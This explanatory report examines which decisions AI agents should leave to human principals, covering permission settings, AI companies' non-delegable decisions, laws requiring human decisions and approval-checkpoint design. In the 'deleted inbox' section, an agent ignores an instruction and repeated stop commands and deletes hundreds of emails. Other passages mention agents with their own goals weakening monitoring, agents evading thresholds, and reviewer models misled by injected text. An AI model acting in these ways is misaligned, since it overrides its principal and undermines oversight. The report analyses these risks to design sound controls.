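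Anthropic largely lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, choose which decisions need their approval. Huang and Zhou count five permission settings, from one where the agent asks before doing anything dangerous to one with no checkpoints. Programmers can therefore keep many technical decisions for themselves, or none.

In Singapore's framework, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a medical or legal matter, or doing something that could create liability. It also recommends approval for irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else for which the user has chosen to require it. Its examples of irreversible actions include all payments and communications, so if a company applied them literally, its agents would have to ask for approval very often.

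Requiring approval for unusual behaviour is also useful, because what counts as unusual depends on what the agent normally does. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. The same rule would have required approval for the inner-tube contract, which was far larger than any earlier order.

Neither OpenAI nor IMDA has a separate category for choices that people want to make themselves. OpenAI's ban on messaging the user's colleague protects one such choice. IMDA's provision for users' own boundaries could protect others, but users would have to think of each boundary before the agent faced the choice.

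### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

AI companies are also principals, because they use AI agents to build new models. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results. The figures appear in a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them.

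In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) worry that companies will soon let AI agents decide which experiments to run and approve decisions that are now up to senior staff. An agent with its own goals could then approve the release of an unsafe model, or weaken the monitoring that might expose it. They want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a disclosure standard quickly.

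Under one proposal, companies would disclose which decisions they refuse to delegate to AI agents, confidentially to the government, in published safety reports, or both. These might include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, relaxing oversight of AI agents, and shutting agents down. Companies would also report how often staff reject proposals that testers have deliberately made faulty, and describe any case in which an AI agent made a decision the company had refused to delegate.

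Companies have made few commitments so far. Senior staff and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which of these the companies promise to leave to humans as AI agents improve. In a stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it did not specify which decisions.

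The proposal calls these decisions non-delegable, but a company that reserves a decision voluntarily can hand it to agents later, and competition gives it a reason to. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents become faster, a company gives up more progress while it waits for a person, which raises c in the expected-loss rule.

The company's estimate of L may also be too low, because the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous release. A release decision would be non-delegable in the strict sense only if a law stopped the company from handing it to software. Disclosure wouldn't stop the company, but it would let a government notice when a company's list got shorter.

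### A list with three levels

A useful default for most principals is to let the agent make routine decisions alone, require specific authorisation for riskier ones, and always make a small number themselves.

| Level | Decisions | In the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Reading and comparing what the task requires, writing drafts, taking steps the agent can easily undo, making routine purchases within a clear limit, and sharing details the task needs with a recipient the principal expects | Checking stock and placing a fifth small order with the usual supplier |
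| Ask unless specifically authorised | Permanently deleting valued files, spending unusual amounts, accepting continuing obligations or giving up legal rights, sharing private information with an unexpected recipient, making decisions with serious effects on other people, sending sensitive personal messages, and starting sub-agents | Signing a supply contract, unless the owner has approved contracts up to a stated length and total cost |
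| Never without the principal | Acts that the law requires the principal to perform or approve in person, decisions about what the principal ultimately wants to achieve, and changes to the agent's own limits, logs or checkpoints | Turning the shop into a café, or raising the agent's own spending limit |

Specific authorisation means the principal has identified the kind of decision and set limits on it. If a shop owner tells an agent to "sign for up to six months and $3,000 in total" with a supplier, the agent may sign a contract within those limits. An instruction to "handle the supplier" isn't specific enough for the agent to sign a year's contract. Even with specific authorisation, the agent should ask again if the shop's sales collapse the following week.

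IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer in total. The system blocks anything outside those terms, so the agent can pay the whole staff without asking about each salary, even though payroll involves large sums and sensitive data.

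The brother's letter belongs on the middle level. A person can decide to let an agent answer family letters, even if others find it odd, and nobody else is entitled to overrule them. The last level contains fewer personal decisions, such as turning the shop into a café, because if the person handed those over, the agent would have nobody's purposes to serve.

Changes to the agent's own limits are on the last level for a different reason. If the agent may raise its limit whenever it thinks a higher one would be useful, the owner has not set a limit at all. The owner can still set a conditional limit in advance, such as one that rises to $3,000 if prices go up by 10%. The list is stricter here than OpenAI's instructions, which allow a model to modify itself with explicit authorisation.

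An agent should refuse some acts even with approval, such as forging a signature, and Huang and Zhou's "deny" list can block them.

### Why a fixed list will be wrong for somebody

Critics of fixed lists can point out that what counts as routine differs between principals. A travel agency buys non-refundable tickets all day, but the same tickets may be a retired couple's largest purchase of the year. A list cautious enough for the couple would make an AI agent useless to the travel agency. Similarly, a news photographer deletes hundreds of pictures after each assignment, but a list that allowed this without approval could let a family's agent delete their wedding pictures.

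Even for the same person, an action can also be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Sharing a calendar with a colleague is harmless unless it shows an interview with a competitor or an appointment with a cancer specialist. A list that permits calendar sharing would allow it even then, whereas a perceptive assistant would notice the problem. An agent may also find a way around precise wording. If a list requires approval for contracts of twelve months or more, an agent trying to finish its task may sign one for eleven months.

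On this view, an agent that understands context should rely on that understanding. OpenAI leans partly toward this view in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while being careful about the effects of their actions.

These objections are convincing reasons not to use one list for everybody, but they don't show that agents should decide for themselves when to ask. An agent that misreads a situation is also likely to misjudge whether it needs approval, so its judgement fails just when the principal is relying on it. A principal can also read a list before the agent starts work, but can only find out afterwards how good the agent's judgement is.

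Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use a coding agent called CodeBuddy, whose approval rules combine a list of actions with adjustments for context. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy can read files freely but has to ask before it edits them, runs commands or sends requests over the network. Users can relax these defaults for a low-risk project, such as internal documentation, and tighten them for one that gives the agent access to sensitive data. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a command can last for a whole project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but includes something suspicious.

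It is safer for an agent to use its own judgement to ask more often than to ask less often. A needless question takes a few minutes of the principal's time, although too many would make the principal careless. If the agent wrongly skips a question, the principal may never learn that there was a decision to make. An agent should therefore be free to ask about an unusual action on the "act alone" level, but only the principal should move a decision down to that level. One shop owner might let the agent handle six-month contracts alone after approving three of them, while another may always want to see every contract.

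## Decisions for which the law already requires a human

The owner of the bicycle shop can let an AI agent sign supply contracts alone because the owner pays for its mistakes. But suppose the shop is in Germany and sells bicycles on credit, and the owner lets the agent decide which customers qualify. A customer the agent turns down never agreed to this arrangement, and European law gives that customer rights that the owner can't waive, however much the owner trusts the agent.

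Some laws that require a human decision protect the principal. For example, the rule that clients decide whether to settle a lawsuit protects the client, who can generally delegate that decision to the lawyer. Other laws protect someone else, such as a borrower, a patient or the other side in a lawsuit. The principal's approval can't replace that protection, because the principal is usually the party the law is meant to restrain. Only the person affected might be able to waive it.

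### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 can therefore apply to an agent that refuses credit to a customer, but it doesn't apply to one that orders inner tubes from a wholesaler, because that order isn't a decision about an individual.

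A company may still automate such a decision if necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The consent must come from the person affected, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Even after consenting, the person can demand human intervention, give their side of the story and contest the result. In these cases, the first human involvement may come after the software has decided.

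Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibited automated decisions or only let people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) wrote in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that this question had far-reaching consequences for companies and the people they judge. If people had to invoke the right, a bank could automate every refusal until a customer complained. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that the article is a prohibition in principle, so a bank needs one of the exceptions before it automates these decisions.

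The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

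As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the disputed question was whether a score counts as a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score or that refusing credit was serious enough for the article to apply. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that if the score was not a decision, OQ might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

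The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. According to the law firm TLT, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if lenders overruled a third of poor scores.

The ruling makes it risky for a company to describe its AI agent as merely advisory. Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and a manager reads only the top ten applications. For the other 490, the ranking was very probably the decision, and human review just before the job offer would come too late to help them.

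The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop the change. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced the article with four new ones, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new British rules allow more automation, as long as the people affected can contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. They keep a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as medical records.

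### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit checks and border control. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

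Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what the human overseer must be able to do. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a system could comply even if its overseer intervened only once a year.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do the most harm in these areas.

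A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. But if the same blurred photographs mislead both reviewers, as many as 20% could.

Organisations don't yet have to comply with these rules. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

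### Health insurers and court filings

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a human decision in particular fields. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

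The law still lets software approve treatment. It requires a human only for denials, because a wrongly denied scan may harm the patient's health, while the insurer just loses some money if it approves one by mistake.

Other states have passed similar laws. Texas prohibits automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review such denials personally and use independent medical judgement. These laws respond to a real concern. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 claim rejections in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

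Court filings also need a human signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written motion, or the party must sign it if they have no lawyer. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that the legal arguments are tenable and that the factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A client can't excuse the lawyer from this duty, because the rule protects the court and the opponent.

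An AI agent can write a motion under Rule 11, but a person must sign it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting document without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Requiring a signature did not keep the false citations from reaching the court, but it did establish who was responsible for them.

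### New rules for AI agents in China

Most of these laws are older than today's AI agents, but in May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued policy guidelines specifically for agents. The guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for clear boundaries between decisions only users may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions agents may make autonomously. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous decisions and the final say over them.

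These categories are close to the three levels suggested for the bicycle shop, but the guidelines don't say which decisions belong in each. Geopolitechs asks whether agents will be able to make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans. Approving loans differs from the others because the borrower, who has the most to lose, isn't the agent's user. Giving the user the final say doesn't protect the borrower, but a separate Chinese privacy law lets people refuse important decisions made only by automated means.

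China's payment industry has been more specific. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026) describes a convention that the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued in August. It covers agents that assist with payments, agents that pay autonomously under preset conditions, and agents that pay autonomously under broad conditions. Before offering either form of autonomous payment to the public, a member company must report it to the association and test it. Members must also agree with each user on the limits of the agent's authority and verify that the user intends the transaction. The convention is self-regulation for the association's members. Most services so far only assist with payments.

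A November notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology covers phones and other devices sold with an agent already installed. The ministry wants app developers to declare whether they agree to agents using their apps, according to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). A phone's owner might therefore approve an action that the app's developer has not agreed to.

Military decisions have the most serious consequences for the people affected, but governments have agreed on little about them. After the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", which could mean anything from a human approving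 each strike to a human being able to switch the system off.

### The officer who accepts everything

A law that requires a human decision has to distinguish between a person making the decision and a person just clicking to approve it. In joint guidelines on automated decisions in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still fully automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The new British law similarly treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

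The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role in some of them was little more than symbolic.

Suppose an officer at a benefits agency receives 240 recommendations from an AI agent in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and accepts them all. The officer may still be making the decisions. Someone who reads each file and agrees with a good recommendation has made a decision, just as a judge does when agreeing with a well-argued brief.

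An officer's record of approving all 240 recommendations looks suspicious once the agency knows how often the agent is wrong. If each recommendation independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 240 were right is 0.98^240, or less than 1%. The officer almost certainly approved some mistakes, probably about five. Requiring the officer to reject a certain share wouldn't help, because an officer could meet the quota by rejecting people at random. The agency would learn more by slipping in a few plainly wrong recommendations and seeing whether the officer notices.

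If the officer never opens the files, the result depends on which law applies.

| Law | What it demands of the human | If the reviewer accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the outcome, with the authority and competence to change it | The decision counts as automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | The system's design may still comply, although the agency may have failed to assign a competent overseer |
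| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional's review of the patient's own circumstances | Each denial breaks the law, even if it was medically correct |
| Rule 11 | A reasonable inquiry before signing | The paper is validly signed, but the court can punish the signer if its contents prove baseless |

The table applies each law only to the kind of reviewer it covers, because deciding benefits, signing motions and judging whether surgery is necessary are different jobs. Only SB 1120 specifies in any detail what the reviewer must examine. This makes compliance with it the easiest to check, because an insurer's computer records can show whether the doctor opened the patient's file.

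### Can a human requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such laws can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, partly because they tend to defer to software even when it is wrong. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. A government that would never let an unreliable program cut off benefits by itself might buy the same program if an officer has to approve its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer.

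Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve both before the agency adopts the system. He didn't conclude that governments should remove the human. The AI Act partly meets his demands by requiring providers to manage risks and test high-risk systems, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to prove that the overseers catch errors.

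One reply is that the human is there for more than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles a person can play in an automated system, including taking responsibility, slowing a process down and treating those affected with dignity. Similarly, the lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, reads Article 22 as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On this view, a hearing before an official can be worth having even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

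This reply is convincing when the human listens to the applicant, but much less so when an officer has two minutes per file. That officer offers the applicant neither accuracy nor a hearing, and the officer's approval mainly protects the agency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price themselves want lawmakers to decide which role the human should play and then provide the conditions that role requires.

Human review is easier to defend when the reviewer can get information the software didn't have. If a customer's score is low because of a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, a reviewer who sees only the score will confirm the mistake. The reviewer has a good chance of correcting it if they must hear from the customer before refusing credit.

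## How an approval checkpoint works

An approval checkpoint is software that stops an AI agent after the model has proposed an action but before the agent carries it out. The checkpoint then gets a human decision and acts on it. This is needed whether the law requires a human to decide or the principal simply wants to.

### From proposal to record

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent proposes to accept the supplier's offer of a one-year contract. The software around the agent pauses the action and checks it against a list of rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule sends it to the principal for approval.

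The order of the rules matters when more than one applies. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the shop's software worked this way, a rule allowing all dealings with the usual supplier couldn't override one requiring approval for contracts. Huang and Zhou's design checks allow rules before it asks a human, so the broad rule would let a contract with that supplier through.

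The software then shows the request to the principal. In Anthropic's example, the request contains a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can approve the command once, approve all similar commands from then on, switch to automated review or refuse. If the user refuses and adds a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason and carries on working. The comment can explain whether the whole approach is wrong or only one command. If the user refuses without a comment, Claude Code usually stops and waits for the user.

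Some systems also let the principal edit the action. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon Web Services, describes an assistant that employees use to book leave. An employee who asks for three days off sees on a form that the leave would start on a Sunday and corrects the date. An edited action needs checking again. The agent may have confirmed that three days fit within the employee's balance of five, but if the employee then changes the three to 100, the booking system has to catch the error.

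Once the principal has answered, the software runs or stops the action and records what happened. Amazon Web Services' guidance for developers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends recording who reviewed the action, when they received the request, when they answered and what they decided. The record should also contain the request as the principal saw it. Otherwise, the log could show that the shop owner tapped "yes" at 9:14 but not whether the twelve-month term was on the screen.

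### The deleted inbox

An instruction to ask first is not a checkpoint, because an agent can fail to follow it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026), was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), it deleted emails from her inbox despite such an instruction.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended all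 its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise earlier text to make room, and the summary left out the instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had also tried to remove every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

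Under either explanation, her protection depended on what text the model received and how the model responded to it. The agent later apologised and told her it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get explicit approval in future. But that rule is also text for the model to follow, so it could fail in the same way.

A setting in the surrounding software would have survived the summary, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory. In Claude Code, if a user types "don't push", meaning that Claude shouldn't upload code changes, the program that reviews Claude's actions will enforce that limit. But Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when the software shortens the conversation, and tells users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule to their settings.

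The control that stops an agent should be outside the model too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite IMDA's case study of OpenClaw, which recommends running such controls on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, goes further and assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent completely. It gives the agent no direct access to the network or to passwords, so any action that affects the outside world has to go through a system that checks it. The paper presents an architecture, not the results of a trial.

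Yue's agent only had to suggest deletions, so a simpler solution was also available: giving it permission to read email but not to delete it. A checkpoint becomes useful when the agent must also carry out the deletions its principal approves.

### What a valid sign-off needs

If the lawyers' standard of informed consent applied to AI agents, an approval would be valid only if it came from the right person, that person knew the actual consequences and the alternatives, and the approval covered the exact action the agent took.

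Approval should come from the principal or someone the principal has authorised to approve that kind of decision. A bicycle shop's Saturday assistant may be able to unlock the shop's tablet, but that doesn't entitle them to approve a year's contract. The agent can't approve its own work either. By default, the program that reviews Claude's actions stops Claude from approving code changes that Claude submitted.

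The request should describe consequences in plain words. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasons, its sources of information or the possible consequences. But reviewers can't read everything the agent has read, so AWS advises storing the full material where they can open it and highlighting the main points. The software should copy the price, term and recipient directly from the contract, because a model that has misread the contract would repeat its mistake in a summary.

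The alternatives matter because a yes-or-no question can make an offer look like the only way to reach the goal. The owner wants inner tubes on the shelves and may approve a bad contract if the request doesn't mention that another small order would do.

The software can tie an approval to the exact action by storing the details the principal approved and comparing them with the action just before it runs. If the price or the recipient has changed, the approval is void and the agent has to ask again. Similarly, Claude Code can block an action if another program has altered it since an automated review. In *AgenticOS*, each permission applies to a particular agent, task and budget, so nobody can reuse it for something else.

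When a price changes constantly, the agent can ask for approval up to a limit, such as "up to $430" for a flight that currently costs $412. Few people would want a second request because the fare rose to $415 while they were reading the first.

### Two requests for the same contract

A request that read "Approve payment of $1,500 to your usual supplier?" would be a poor one, because it describes the first payment and not the contract. Assuming that the contract doesn't allow early cancellation, a good request would be:

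> Should the agent sign a one-year contract with your usual supplier? You would pay $1,500 a month for inner tubes, $18,000 in total, and could not cancel early. The shop uses about $6,000 worth a year. You could instead order a month's supply for about $500 or ask for a smaller contract. If you don't answer by 5 p.m. on Friday, the agent will not sign.

If the supplier was offering a discount, the request should mention that too, because its purpose is to inform the owner, not to talk them out of the deal.

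The good request takes longer to read, but it is worth the time if it makes the owner more likely to notice the problem. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of noticing it with the poor request and a 60% chance with the good one. Using the same invented figures as before (a 10% chance that the owner would refuse and a loss of $12,000), asking saves an expected $120 with the poor request and $720 with the good one.

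### Approving actions, plans and standing rules

A principal doesn't have to approve each action separately. The alternatives ask less of the principal, but each of them leaves something open.

| Variant | In the bicycle shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per action | The owner approves every order | Whether the owner still reads the twentieth request |
| Approval of a plan | The owner approves a plan for restocking before spring | What the agent may do if a step fails |
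| Standing rule | The agent may reorder inner tubes from the usual supplier | Whether the rule still suits the shop next year |
| Spending limit | The agent may spend up to $2,000 a month | Whether a purchase below the limit is sensible |
| Review by a second model | Another model compares each order with the owner's instructions | Whether the owner would agree with that model |
| Review afterwards | The owner can cancel an order within 24 hours | What happens if the owner doesn't look in time |

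Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, offers two kinds of approval for each action. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses and the user can only approve or reject the proposed action. With "return of control", the agent hands the proposed action to the developer's application, which can let the user edit it before the application carries it out. The leave form works this way. AWS recommends the second kind where precision matters, although it takes more work to build.

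Neither form guarantees that the approval is meaningful. The developer chooses which actions require approval, and the developer's application has to display the request and handle the case where the user never answers. A developer could therefore use Bedrock correctly and still show the shop owner the poor request.

Claude Code's plan mode lets a user approve a whole plan. Claude reads the files, writes a plan and normally can't edit the user's code until the user accepts it. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it first. The first option for accepting it is "Yes, and use auto mode", which approves the plan and also lets Claude carry it out without asking the user again, while a second model reviews the later steps. The user can instead accept the plan and approve each edit by hand.

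A principal who grants a standing rule is judging the agent's later actions in advance. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. The software offers that option only when the request can show everything the rule would allow. AWS advises developers to limit each standing approval to a specific command or resource and to make it revocable. It also advises them either to exclude riskier actions or to ask for confirmation again at intervals. It rejects approvals that cover a whole type of action, because they remove human oversight from every action of that type.

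### Review by a second model

Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model reviews many of Claude's actions before they run. The actions it blocks by default include mass-deleting cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

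AWS is more sceptical of such reviewers and wants fixed rules to determine how risky an action is, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads it. Anthropic partly addresses this objection by removing web pages, file contents and other tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to the reviewing model. Users' own rules also take precedence in most cases, so the reviewing model can't approve something that a deny rule forbids.

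A second model can stop mistakes, but its approval can't replace the principal's. It may correctly confirm that the inner-tube contract comes from a known supplier and fits the instruction to keep tubes in stock, but neither fact shows whether the owner wants to be tied to that supplier for a year. For a reserved decision, the second model should be able to block the action or send it to the principal, but not approve it.

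### Review afterwards

In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the result before the agent commits to it or continues. This works well for a draft or a change to a file. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that the user can undo each group in one step. A group might consist of moving 300 photographs and renaming their folders.

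An action is harder to undo once another person relies on it. The owner can withdraw from a signed contract only if the contract or the law allows it, so to provide an undo period, the software would have to hold the acceptance for 24 hours before sending it. If the owner doesn't cancel in that time, the contract goes ahead. Such an undo period treats silence as approval, so it is suitable only for decisions that the agent could have made alone.

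### When nobody answers

At an ordinary checkpoint, silence should count as a refusal. AWS recommends setting a time limit, passing the request to a second reviewer and, if nobody responds, normally blocking the action. According to its documentation, OpenClaw now has similar rules for commands that need approval. It blocks the command by default if the agent cannot reach a person, and it treats a request that times out as denied.

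Blocking can cause harm. If the owner doesn't answer a question about renewing the shop's insurance, the shop may end up uninsured. To avoid this, the principal can choose a fallback in advance, such as renewing the existing policy for one month. The request should state the fallback, as the good request for the inner-tube contract does, so that the principal knows what will happen if they don't answer.

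A late answer can also cause trouble. If the owner taps "sign" on Monday, after the Friday deadline, the price may have changed or the agent may already have placed a small order instead. The software should respond to a late answer by preparing a new request.

### Emergencies

Under the English doctrine of agency of necessity, someone looking after another person's property may go beyond their authority to protect it if they can't practicably get instructions, the action is reasonably necessary and they act in good faith for the owner. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company had to pay damages for selling a delayed load of tomatoes that was going bad, because it could have contacted the owner first. American law usually reaches similar results by treating reasonable emergency measures as impliedly authorised.

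The same conditions make sense for an AI agent, whatever its legal status. In the case of the burst pipe, the agent should try the owner and any deputy before it calls the plumber. The agent may pay to have the leak stopped, but replacing all the pipes can wait until the owner answers. An offer that "ends tonight" isn't an emergency, since the owner loses only the chance of a bargain, and any seller can invent a deadline.

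An agent that decides for itself what counts as an emergency could bypass any checkpoint. It is safer for the principal to list the emergencies in advance, with a spending limit for each, and for the surrounding software to enforce those limits. The agent should report what it did as soon as it can reach the principal.

### Large commitments in small steps

A series of small actions can add up to a decision that the principal would have wanted to make. If the shop's agent may place orders of up to $600 without asking, thirty orders of $590 would cost $17,700 and never reach the checkpoint. The agent may do this unintentionally by responding to each low-stock warning separately and never adding up the total.

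Huang and Zhou recommend overall budgets for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". With a monthly limit of $2,000 per supplier, an agent placing $590 orders would have to ask before the fourth. The owner should then see the earlier orders as well as the new one, because only their total exceeds the limit.

A running total doesn't help when the first step commits the principal to the rest. A $300 deposit on a $9,000 display stand is well within the shop's limits, but an owner who later refuses the stand would lose the deposit. The agent should ask the owner to approve the whole purchase before it pays the deposit.

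### When principals disagree

If the bicycle shop has two owners, one may approve the contract and the other refuse it. Under the partnership law of most American states, a majority of partners can decide ordinary business matters, but anything else needs every partner's consent, unless the partners have agreed otherwise. Two partners who disagree meet neither requirement, so the agent shouldn't sign the contract, but it can continue with orders that both owners have already authorised.

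In a larger organisation, one person's rules may outrank another's. Zhou and colleagues describe systems in which a company sets limits that individual projects can't override. In Claude Code, a company can require approval for certain connected services, even if an employee has set a rule allowing them. For decisions that need several people's approval, AWS describes workflows that collect it over a long period.

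The software also needs to prevent the agent from asking each owner in turn until one agrees. It should record the first owner's refusal and show it to the second, who may not know about it. Requiring both owners to approve gives each a veto. That is reasonable for a new contract, which the shop can do without, but if one owner vetoed the rent, the shop could lose its premises. The owners should therefore agree beforehand which payments continue during a disagreement.

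## How well people decide when an AI agent asks them

Asking the principal is only worthwhile if the principal might notice that something is wrong. The bicycle shop example gave the owner an invented 60% chance of noticing that a year's contract for inner tubes was a bad one. Researchers have begun to measure how people respond to requests from AI agents. The results so far are discouraging, although the evidence is thin and some of it comes from simulations.

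### An experiment with three kinds of approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day. It tidied their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

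The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

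One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. Before the day began, each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Average time spent |
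|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
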